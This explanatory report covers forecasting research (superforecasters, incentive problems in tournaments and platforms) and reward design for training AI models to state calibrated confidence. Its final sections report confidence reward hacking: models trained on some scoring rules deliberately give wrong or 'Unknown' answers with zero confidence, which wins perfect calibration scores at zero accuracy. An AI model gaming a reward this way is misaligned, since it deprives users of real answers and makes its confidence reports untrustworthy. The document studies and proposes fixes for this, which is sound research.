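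Seeing other people's probabilities improved accuracy, and working in a team improved it further. Averaging several forecasts is an obvious counterpart to the first gain. Much of the second probably came from interaction between team members. Mellers and colleagues report that members shared news articles, exchanged reasons and encouraged one another, and that those who commented more tended to be more accurate. Copies of a model can exchange reasons too, but they start with the same knowledge, so their exchanges would add less information than those between a lawyer and an economist.

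### Superforecasters

After each season, the project invited the most accurate 2% of its forecasters to work together in elite teams and called them superforecasters. In the second year there were 60 of them, in five teams of twelve. The table shows their average Brier scores that year, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
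|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained individuals were in its last. They were also better calibrated than trained teams and had higher resolution.

Luck can't explain much of this, because the results of the top 2% didn't fall back towards the average the next year. But the project picked these people and gave them better colleagues, a title and more attention all at once. No comparable group of top forecasters stayed in ordinary teams, so the data can't separate talent from the effects of the elite teams. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".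 They point to ability, practised skill, motivation and a richer environment.

Effort was certainly one reason for the improvement. Superforecasters made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 in regular teams. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, members of elite teams were also more likely to share news and question their teammates. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of 743 participants, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did training and teamwork. The volunteers were also an unusual group. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* argues that people who take up forecasting would probably outperform the general public through interest and effort, even if calibration training did nothing.

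Developers can do the equivalent of picking talented forecasters by training several models and keeping the best. This can work even if nobody knows why one model is better, as long as the developers confirm their choice on new questions. Forecasters' pride in belonging to an elite team has no obvious equivalent for models.

### Less bias, more information or less noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for identifying what changed in people's forecasts when their scores improved, since the scores alone don't show this. It illustrates the model with a game in which forecasters give the probability that two fair coins both land heads. The table adapts this example, with Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale.

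| What the forecaster does | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coins are fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first coin (information) | 50% or 0% | 0.125 |
| Thinks each coin lands heads 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
| Sees an unrelated coin and mistakes it for the first (noise) | 50% or 0% | 0.250 |

The forecasters who see a coin give the same mixture of answers whatever the outcome, so the variation in their answers is noise. Information would make their answers vary with the outcome.

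For real events, the model assumes that all the relevant evidence, past and future, adds up to a quantity Z, and that the event happens if Z is above zero. Z follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Each forecaster has only an imperfect reading of it, X. The three components are:

- bias: the mean of X minus the mean of Z
- information: the covariance of X and Z
- noise: the variance of X minus that covariance

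The forecaster then reports Φ(X ÷ √(1 − information)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That would be the correct probability if X contained no bias or noise, so the model assumes that forecasters don't notice the bias and noise in their own judgment.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from 30 days before each question settled. The effect of removing noise depends on how much bias and information there is, so they changed the components one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averaged the results. The table shows how much changing each component lowered the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score.

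| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teamwork, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Teamwork, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
| Superforecasters, against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |

Noise reduction accounts for the largest part of every gain. This is surprising for the training, which the project designed to remove biases. The model's definitions partly explain this. Bias means consistently overestimating or underestimating the chance that the status quo will change. Overconfidence counts as noise, because random error tends to push forecasts too far towards 0 or 100%. The result therefore fits the finding that training mainly reduced overconfidence.

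The superforecasters' advantage also came more from having less noise in their forecasts than from reading the news unusually perceptively. The researchers acknowledge that systematic effects missing from their model could show up as noise, although the model recovered the right values in tests on simulated data. The comparison with superforecasters also lacks random assignment.

Noise is the easiest component of error for developers to reduce. A language model often gives different probabilities when it answers the same question several times. If five answers have independent random errors of the same size, averaging them cuts the error variance to one fifth. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found that simple averaging of human forecasts from tournaments also works almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging can't correct a bias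 that all the answers share, or supply a fact that the model lacks.

### Small updates and precise numbers

Atanasov and colleagues studied how 515 people who forecast alone revised their forecasts. They measured each person's habits on half of the questions and accuracy on the other half, and repeated this with different random splits. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question and changed their estimate by 20 percentage points at a time, while superforecasters made about five and changed theirs by 11 points.

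An untrained forecaster with average habits had a predicted Brier score of 0.36 on the 0-to-2 scale. The predicted score was 0.33 for a forecaster who updated one standard deviation more often than average, and also for one whose updates were one standard deviation smaller than average. People who often re-entered an old forecast unchanged scored slightly worse.

People who updated their forecasts in small steps had usually started with better forecasts, so they had less to correct. Their results don't show that smaller steps make forecasts better. When the researchers recalculated everyone's final forecasts with updates 20–30% larger, accuracy improved by 0.3%. A reward for small updates could therefore teach a model to make a poor first forecast and stay close to it. Daily scoring is safer because it rewards whatever change the evidence justifies.

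The evidence for a link with training is stronger because the project assigned training at random. The researchers report in Scientific American that trained forecasters updated their forecasts more often and in smaller steps. A developer can rerun a model whenever there is fresh news, without the persistence people need to return to a question week after week.

Forecasters also benefited from using precise numbers. Accuracy fell when political scientists rounded the tournament's forecasts into a few broad categories, like the verbal scales intelligence analysts use. Satopää and colleagues suspect that training helped people turn vague phrases such as "very likely" into consistent probabilities. A 95% forecast implies odds of 19 to 1, while a 90% forecast implies only 9 to 1. A model can write either number just as easily, but the Brier reward gives it little incentive to distinguish between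 them.

### Weather forecasters and prompt feedback

A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, then makes another forecast of the same kind. Moore and colleagues compare their volunteers with the meteorologists, famous for their good calibration, whom Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler studied in 1977. The meteorologists' next-day rain forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.13, while the volunteers averaged 0.14 in a question's last week and 0.10 on its last day. Brier scores depend on how hard the questions are as well as on calibration, so the comparison is only rough.

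Expert bridge players and racetrack bettors are also well calibrated, and Mellers and colleagues observe that all these groups receive clear, repeated feedback. The political experts in Tetlock's earlier research, by contrast, were persistently overconfident. They had no prompt feedback, no practice in using probabilities and no reward for accuracy. However, comparisons between professions can't isolate the effect of feedback, because meteorologists, for example, also have good data and physical models of the atmosphere.

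Forecasters' calibration improved between the start and end of a tournament season, but those with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than those with one. Perhaps people learn slowly from feedback that arrives after months, on questions that have little in common. Faster feedback also has limits. In a laboratory study from 1980, people had 45 minutes of training and then 22 test sessions of an hour each. According to Moore and colleagues, studies of this kind found some benefit, but it faded and carried over poorly to other tasks.

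Feedback from one event can also mislead. In September 2011, IARPA asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill anyone in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, which matched the historical frequency, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals, even though starting from the historical frequency was sensible. Training a model on that question alone would push it towards predicting clashes. Errors in both directions cancel out only over a large number of questions.

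Developers can give a model immediate feedback on any question with a known answer. For future events, they must wait for the outcome or use questions that were settled after the model's training data ended. The laboratory result is a reason to test the trained model on unfamiliar kinds of question, since calibration learned on one kind may not transfer to another.

### Short horizons and the comparison with analysts

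IARPA needed answers within the life of the tournament. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) reports that the tournament's questions covered periods from a few weeks to several months. The results are therefore weak evidence about forecasts for the next decade. They are also weak evidence about forecasts of very rare events, because IARPA preferred questions whose outcome was in real doubt. Rewards for AI systems have the same limits if they depend on questions being settled.

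The Good Judgment Project's best-known result is that its best-performing aggregation method beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. Popular accounts often credit the superforecasters instead, as *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* did until discussion led to a correction. The method gave some forecasters more weight than others, favoured recent forecasts and then moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 100%, a step called extremizing. The result therefore doesn't show that a typical superforecaster would beat a typical analyst.

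Extremizing makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. If several people each arrive at 70% for different reasons, their combined evidence may justify 85%. Developers should be cautious about extremizing a model's answers, because five answers from one model to the same prompt rest on largely the same evidence. Moving their average from 70% to 85% could bring back the overconfidence that training was meant to remove.

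## How prizes and rankings reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting honestly. But most forecasting contests award prizes by rank, to whoever finishes first or in the top few, and an honest report may be a poor way to win one.

### One prize for ten forecasters

Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance of happening. The forecaster with the best Brier score wins a prize, and forecasters who tie split it. If all ten report 70%, each receives a tenth of the prize. But if one of them reports 71% instead, that forecaster has the best score whenever the event happens, and so wins the whole prize 70% of the time. The change worsens their expected Brier score by only 0.0001.

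The others can respond with 72%, and so on up to 100%. They won't all stay at 100%, because anyone who switched to 0% would win 30% of the time. In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 100% and three report 0%, although all ten believe the probability is 70%. Each receives a tenth of the prize on average, as before, and would get less if they alone changed their report.

The average of those ten reports is still 70%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) mentions a model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. An organiser who wants only the crowd's average may therefore lose little. But the individual forecasts no longer show how sure each forecaster is, and someone who consults an AI system usually sees only one forecast.

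Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, modelled two forecasters who want to score well and also to beat each other. They showed that such forecasters should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 100%. Well-calibrated people can therefore look overconfident in a contest, and anyone who uses their forecasts should allow for this.

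Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, runs a yearly competition to predict American college basketball games. Witkowski and colleagues quote the 2017 winner, Andrew Landgraf, who modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Exaggeration can help a forecaster's ranking more than skill does. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated 10,000 tournaments, each with 35 forecasters and ten yes-or-no questions. Skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100% were the most likely to reach the top five. Equally skilled forecasters who reported honestly were the least likely, behind even the unskilled group.

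A longer list of questions, which organisers often hope will solve the problem, helps only in some cases. In another of the simulations, the gain from distorting a single forecast shrank sharply after about ten questions. But Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that honest forecasting can fail to be the best strategy however many questions there are. Their counterexample is a forecaster who knows far more than everyone else.

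Suppose a strong forecaster knows that each of 20 independent events has an 80% chance, while her rivals know nothing and always say 50%. If she reports 80%, she beats them when at least 14 of the events happen, which has a 91% chance. If she reports 65%, she needs only 12 events, so her chance of winning rises to 99%, although her expected score falls. Weak forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate instead, since they need a lucky surprise to catch up. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will be roughly honest if each is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and thinks either of them could win.

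### How often the best forecaster wins

Even when every contestant is honest, the best forecaster may not win. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated 300 contestants who answered 100 questions with true probabilities from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low. This error ranged from zero for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst.

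In one-on-one comparisons, a contestant whose forecasts were 10 points off won 92% of the time against one whose forecasts were 20 points off. In the full tournament, however, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

For example, if each of 100 events has a true probability of 50%, a perfect forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25 on every question, or 25 in total. A rival who says 40% or 60% at random averages a total of 26, but has about a one in seven chance of getting lucky and scoring below 25, which beats the perfect forecaster. Against twenty such rivals, the perfect forecaster has only about a 5% chance of not being beaten.

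The effect was weaker when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Aldous also notes that the model treats contestants' errors as independent, whereas real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so their results vary less by luck. The Good Judgment Project's top 2% stayed accurate the following year, so its selection found some skill. First place in a single contest of 100 questions is much weaker evidence of skill.

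### A lottery that restores honest incentives

Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest can make honesty strictly the best policy if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner. With a single yes-or-no event and rivals' forecasts held fixed, any report has one of four results: the forecaster always wins, never wins, wins only if the event happens, or wins only if it doesn't. A forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so many different reports must give the same chance of winning.

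Their solution is a lottery called ELF (Event Lotteries Forecasting). For one event and n forecasters, it works as follows:

1. Give each forecaster a score of 1 minus their Brier score, so that higher is better and every score lies between 0 and 1.
2. Subtract the average score of the other forecasters.
3. Divide the difference by n and add it to 1/n. The result is the forecaster's chance of winning.
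4. Draw the winner using those chances.

As a formula:

Chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − others' average score) ÷ n

The forecasters' chances of winning are never negative and always add up to 1. In the example with ten forecasters, honest reports still give each a 10% chance. A forecaster who alone moves to 71% now has a 10.06% chance if the event happens and a 9.86% chance if it doesn't, which averages 9.999%, so exaggerating no longer helps. Attitudes to risk don't matter either, because with only one prize, a forecaster wants the highest chance of winning it.

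A simpler lottery would give each forecaster a chance equal to their share of the total score, but forecasters could then improve their chances by exaggerating. Suppose one forecaster believes 50% and their only rival reports 100%. Reporting 50% gives the first forecaster a 71% chance of winning, while reporting 80% gives them a 74% chance. This happens because the organiser divides by a larger total if the event happens than if it doesn't, so the two outcomes count unequally. Standard GRPO has a similar fault because it divides by the spread of a group's rewards.

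Under ELF, the winner depends heavily on chance. For a contest with many events, the organiser averages each forecaster's chances of winning over the events and then draws one winner. This keeps honest forecasting optimal even when the events are linked, but it also means that no one in a field of n forecasters can have more than a 2/n chance of winning. In a field of 100, a forecaster whose Brier score is 0.05 better than the others' average has a 1.05% chance, barely above the 1% they would have in a purely random draw.

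A second version, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster's chance of winning the prize slowly approaches 100%. Suppose one of ten forecasters has a Brier score 0.05 better than each of the other nine. That forecaster wins 10.5% of the lotteries, and each rival wins about 9.9%. After about 26,000 events, the expected lead over any one rival is twice the standard deviation due to luck. When Aldous instead added up the scores of two forecasters with a gap of roughly that size, the better one came out ahead about nine times in ten after 100 questions.

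I-ELF also does not guarantee honesty when information about one event changes beliefs about another. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) makes a modest theoretical improvement by proving that the number of events needed grows linearly with the number of forecasters rather than with its square. Monroe and colleagues report that organisers still rarely use such lotteries.

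### Why peer scores stay honest

The subtraction in ELF comes from *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004). The forecasting platform Metaculus uses the same idea in its peer score, which is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of everyone else on the question, multiplied by 100 (Metaculus, *Scores FAQ*). The table shows the peer scores of three forecasters on one event.

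| Report | Peer score if the event happens | Peer score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −46 | +106 |
| 70% | +4 | +29 |
| 90% | +42 | −135 |

Each column adds up to zero, so forecasters gain only at one another's expense. Even so, a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 70%, which earns 12 points on average, while reporting 91% loses 6. If a prize went to the top score instead, the forecaster who reported 70% would never win it, because the 90% forecaster wins if the event happens and the 50% forecaster wins if it doesn't. By reporting 91%, the same forecaster would win 70% of the time.

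The other forecasters' average score may depend on the outcome, but the forecaster's own report doesn't affect it. Subtracting it therefore shifts the expected score of every possible report by the same amount, and the honest report still has the highest expected score. (GRPO's subtraction of a group's average reward is harmless for much the same reason.) Paying by rank also compares forecasters, but the payment depends only on who finishes ahead, not by how much. Forecasters therefore give up expected score for a better chance of finishing just ahead.

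Converting peer scores into prize money can bring back the incentive to exaggerate. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided each tournament's prize pool in proportion to the square of each forecaster's total peer score, with nothing for negative totals. Squaring makes large totals disproportionately valuable. Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions, but with too few, the incentive to exaggerate can be strong. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, everyone else reports 50%, and the rivals' totals stay fixed. If the forecaster has 1,000 points from other questions, reporting 72% maximises the expected prize. With only 200 points, the best report is 99.9%, the highest probability Metaculus accepts.

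Metaculus's previous formula was worse. It scored a forecast by the natural logarithm of its ratio to the crowd's median, added up these scores, and took the exponential of the total to work out prizes. The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the expected payment changes linearly with the reported probability. If rivals' payments stayed fixed, anyone who thought the crowd's forecast was too low did best on average by reporting as close to 100% as possible.

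### Faults in forecasting platforms and their repairs

Sempere and Lawsen examined Metaculus and two platforms that ran on Cultivate Labs software, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell. They found bad incentives even where there was no prize for first place.

Some of the incentives to misreport came from letting forecasters choose their questions. A platform may rank people by their average lead over the crowd in Brier score. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows it won't happen. Reporting 0% beats the crowd by less than 0.01. Good forecasters typically led the crowd by at least 0.05, so a perfect answer would have lowered their average lead. The problem disappears if the platform adds up the differences instead of averaging them, as CSET-Foretell did. Metaculus tournaments now do the same with peer scores, counting a skipped question as zero. BenRoesch, a developer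 at Cultivate Labs, said that getting people to forecast at all had been a much bigger problem than their choice of questions.

Metaculus's old points system had the opposite fault of rewarding people simply for making more forecasts. *Mantic Monday* reports that on many questions, even a forecaster who was as wrong as possible gained points. Lawsen or Sempere, one of whom ranked among the site's top 50, thought someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd's median on every question. In November 2023, Metaculus replaced the points with the peer score and a baseline score, which compares forecasts with chance. Copying the crowd still earns a positive peer score on average, so Metaculus at first hides the crowd's forecast on many tournament questions.

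A subtler fault rewarded high early forecasts. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of a question's first two weeks, and otherwise can't happen in the remaining 50. Good Judgment Open averaged Brier scores over the time a question was actually open. If the event happened, the first two weeks made up the whole score; if it didn't, they made up only 2/52 of it. A forecaster who reports r for those two weeks, and 0 afterwards, has an expected score of

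0.1 × (1 − r)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × r²

This is lowest at r = 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. If the weight of each day is fixed in advance, the first two weeks count for 2/52 of the score in both cases, and 10% becomes the best report again. In *New scoring system* (2016), Metaculus announced a fix for questions that end early. Its current rules give a score of zero for every day between the event and the scheduled closing date, and include those days in the average.

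IARPA's tournaments had this fault too. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the winning project, told Sempere and Lawsen that it had pointed out the problem at the time, but other participants voted against correcting it. The company's own platform for superforecasters uses a proper scoring rule. Since the flawed rule can reward overstated probabilities, it may partly explain why extremizing seemed to work, though Sempere and Lawsen think the effect was probably small.

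Competition also discourages people from sharing what they know. Metaculus's Forecasting AI Progress tournament, with $50,000 in prizes, attracted so few forecasts in its first round that the organisers began requiring at least three comments from each participant. One top-ten forecaster said they commented less once they realised that sharing hurt their chances. Some people have even spread false information. In 2017, an unknown firm, Delphi Analytica, published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. The next day, the price of a bet on Stabenow on the betting site PredictIt fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. BenRoesch points out that misleading comments are easier to detect on his company's platforms because everyone can see a forecaster's probabilities.

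Peer scores still discourage forecasters from helping each other, because helping a rival lowers one's own score. Sempere and Lawsen suggest paying a group for its joint accuracy or rewarding useful comments. A student contest run by Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative tried rewarding comments. It also avoided a large first prize. According to RAND, the top five forecasters received between $615 and $927. RAND's initiative, which has since closed, was the eventual successor to CSET-Foretell. It still ranked forecasters by their Brier scores relative to the crowd, but it also paid monthly stipends to some people with good records.

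Linked questions also make exaggeration more attractive when rewards depend only on rank, a problem Sempere and Lawsen don't discuss. Suppose ten events each have a 50% chance of happening, and a contestant says 70% for all of them to beat rivals who honestly say 50%. If the events are independent, the contestant wins only if at least seven happen, which has a 17% chance. If one election decides whether all ten happen or none do, the contestant wins half the time. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. When rewards depend on the score itself, links between questions don't affect the incentive to be honest, because the expected total is the sum of the expected scores.

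### Training rewards and leaderboards for AI

Contests use ranks, squared scores and lotteries because they have a fixed sum to divide. If organisers paid forecasters in proportion to their scores, they wouldn't know the total cost in advance. AI developers don't have this problem, because a training reward is only a number. They can score each forecast separately with a proper scoring rule, use a fixed set of questions that the model can't choose, and give no bonus for coming first.

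Developers can nevertheless create a contest by accident. One common way to train a model is to sample several outputs, keep the best one and train the model to imitate it. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70%, and the model's three sampled forecasts are 60%, 70% and 80%. The 80% forecast gets the best Brier score if the event happens, and the 60% forecast gets it if the event doesn't. The developer therefore never keeps the honest 70% forecast. The kept forecasts average 74%, so training on them teaches the model to exaggerate, even if it doesn't understand the contest.

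Public leaderboards are harder to fix, because the company in first place gets publicity even if the organiser pays nothing. A company can also enter twenty versions of a model and advertise whichever does best, which rewards both luck and exaggeration. Organisers can limit this by scoring every system on the same questions, publishing margins of error with the scores, and testing the leaders again on new questions before naming a winner.

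## Rewarding correct answers and honest confidence together

A weather forecaster can't control whether it rains, but a model that states its confidence in its own answer has some control over whether that answer is right. For example, it can deliberately give a wrong answer. A reward for such a model therefore has to encourage correct answers as well as honest confidence.

We can write any reward of this kind as two functions of the stated confidence c: f(c) for a right answer and g(c) for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c).

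### Why a scoring rule alone rewards wrong answers

With the Brier reward alone, an answer given with confidence c earns f(c) = −(1 − c)² if it is correct and g(c) = −c² if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of naming the capital of Mauritania correctly. If it gives its best answer and honestly states 70% confidence, its expected reward is −0.21. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer, such as "banana", with confidence 0, it earns 0, the highest possible reward. The log score has the same flaw, with an expected reward of −0.61 for the honest attempt and 0 for the deliberately wrong answer.

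Damani and colleagues showed that models do learn this. They took the overconfident model from their correctness-only experiment on HotpotQA, a set of multi-paragraph questions, and trained it further on the Brier reward alone. Its accuracy fell from 63% to zero. It wrote empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which gave it a perfect Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE).

### The RLCR reward

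Their own method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), adds 1 point for a right answer:

- right answer: f(c) = 1 − (1 − c)²
- wrong answer: g(c) = −c²

The expected reward is then

2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

If the model states confidence c in an answer that has a chance p of being right, misreporting lowers its expected reward by (c − p)², just as it would under the Brier score alone. If it reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward is p², which rises with the chance of being right. For example, an honest model can expect 0.36 from an answer with a 60% chance of being right, but only 0.09 from one with a 30% chance.

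The balance between the two parts matters. The table shows the expected reward for an honest attempt under five reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under all of them, so a negative number means that giving up earns more reward than trying.

| Chance of being right | Correctness only | Brier only | RLCR | RLCR with Brier term doubled | Correctness plus log score |
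|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.70 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.90 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

When a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward under RLCR for an honest attempt is 0.3 − 0.21 = 0.09. Doubling the Brier term changes this to 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, and the model then does better to give up on every question where its chance is below 50%. If the reward is correctness plus the log score, that threshold is about 65%.

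### Conditions for a reward that doesn't pay for giving up

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. They asked which pairs of functions rule it out, allowing the bonus for a right answer to vary with the stated confidence. They prove that a smooth reward is non-hackable exactly when it meets three conditions:

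- c × f′(c) + (1 − c) × g′(c) = 0 at every confidence c
- as c increases, f(c) never falls and g(c) never rises
- as c approaches 0, f(c) is at least as large as g(c)

Together, the first two make the reward proper. The third gives the model an incentive to choose the answer most likely to be right. When the model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward grows with the chance of being right at a rate of f(c) − g(c), so a better answer earns a higher expected reward only if the reward for being right is larger than the reward for being wrong at that confidence. This gap is smallest at the lowest confidence, so a designer only has to check it there.

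These conditions also allow ties, where the model can get the highest expected reward without doing its best or reporting honestly. For example, a reward for correctness alone meets the conditions, but it doesn't depend on the confidence the model states. If f always slopes upward and g always slopes downward, the model gets its highest expected reward only by doing its best and reporting honestly.

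RLCR just meets the third condition, because f(0) and g(0) are both 0. Any larger weight on the Brier term fails. If the term is doubled, for example, a right answer at a confidence of 0 scores −1 and a wrong one scores 0. The log score fails at every weight, because the penalty for a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches 0.

Developers can make the log score safe to combine with 1 point for a right answer by clipping the stated confidence. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the lowest possible confidence was 1/202, so the log score's weight could safely be as high as 1 ÷ ln 202, or about 0.19. If the minimum were 0.001, the largest safe weight would be about 0.14.

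### What RLCR achieved

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues used the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the same HotpotQA questions as for the correctness-only reward, with eight paragraphs of text for each question. They removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model couldn't reliably answer many of them. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained it using GRPO without dividing by the spread of rewards.

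The researchers also trained a model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone. Its last column shows an alternative that takes more compute: training a second model of the same size to judge the correctness-trained model's answers.

| Trained on | Tested on | Correctness only: accuracy / ECE | RLCR: accuracy / ECE | Second model: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
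| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% / 0.37 | 62.1% / 0.03 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA | Six unfamiliar sets | 53.9% / 0.46 | 56.2% / 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% / 0.26 | 72.7% / 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five unfamiliar sets | 52.5% / 0.49 | 50.9% / 0.25 | 0.33 |

RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error on HotpotQA, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On the same dataset, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time (a measure called AUROC), compared with 50%, the level of chance, after training on correctness alone. The model was therefore not just stating its average accuracy every time. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR roughly halved the calibration error, but an average gap of 21 to 25 points is still far too large to take the model's stated confidence at face value.

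Most of the improvement came from the reward, though the analysis also helped. When the researchers asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was still 0.09, and its average output fell from 249 tokens to 113.

The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, a newer model. The model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 after training on correctness and 0.23 after RLCR. On unfamiliar questions, its ECE was lower, at 0.29 and 0.17 respectively.

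For mathematics, the researchers tried showing the model 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR began. This improved calibration a little further, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do that brought accuracy back up to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from how the model filled in the answer field, rather than from the difficulty of the answer or the confidence term, so an evaluator should read some outputs before blaming the reward for a fall in accuracy.

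### Confidence reward hacking in practice

Damani and colleagues tested the log version of their reward on a guessing game. Each task had five options with unknown probabilities, and the model saw up to five random draws before predicting the next one. It could also answer −1, which wasn't one of the options, with a confidence of 0. The model trained with correctness plus the log score answered −1 almost every time, which gave it an accuracy of 0 and perfect calibration. The RLCR model kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 0.02.

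The hack was easy to find in the game because the prompt offered −1 as a way to opt out. On HotpotQA, the same log reward caused no collapse, but accuracy (59.5%) and ECE (0.07) were both somewhat worse than with RLCR.

Tan and colleagues found the hack on ordinary question sets. They trained three small models (Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B) on up to four sets: HotpotQA, a version of it with two paragraphs removed at random, and two collections of math problems, BigMath and the harder DeepMath. They counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on easy, medium and hard questions from two of the sets.

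| Reward | HotpotQA with paragraphs removed | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% / 42.5% / 21.0% | 53.1% / 39.4% / 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% / 41.8% / 20.3% | 51.1% / 38.0% / 39.8% |
| RLCR with Brier term doubled | 53.0% / 23.2% / 9.6% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% / 6.2% / 2.0% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| Correctness plus 0.19 × log score | 62.7% / 42.0% / 20.9% | 53.3% / 40.6% / 42.6% |

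On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier term reduced the model's correct answers by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. The theory predicts this, since giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is low. The log score did more damage, as its higher break-even point would suggest, and reducing its weight to 0.19 removed the problem.

The researchers looked at some outputs from the last step of training with the doubled Brier term. All eight sampled answers to one question named the same television company, with a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. All eight answers to another were variations on "Unknown" or "Not enough information", with a confidence of 0. A third question got two attempts at an answer and six refusals.

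Whether a model finds the hack is harder to predict. Neither reward caused a collapse on BigMath or the original HotpotQA. The doubled Brier term left accuracy on hard BigMath questions almost unchanged at 31.9%, although most of those questions were well below the break-even point. Qwen3-4B gave up on many HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs but on hardly any DeepMath problems. Gemma gave up on two thirds of the hard questions under the doubled Brier term but on only 9% under the log score, although the break-even points suggest the opposite pattern.

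Part of the explanation may be that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour a model already tries. Before training, Qwen3-4B declined to answer 27% of the hard HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, but only about 3% of DeepMath problems. That doesn't explain Gemma's results, and Tan and colleagues leave the question open. A short trial without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a hackable reward is safe.

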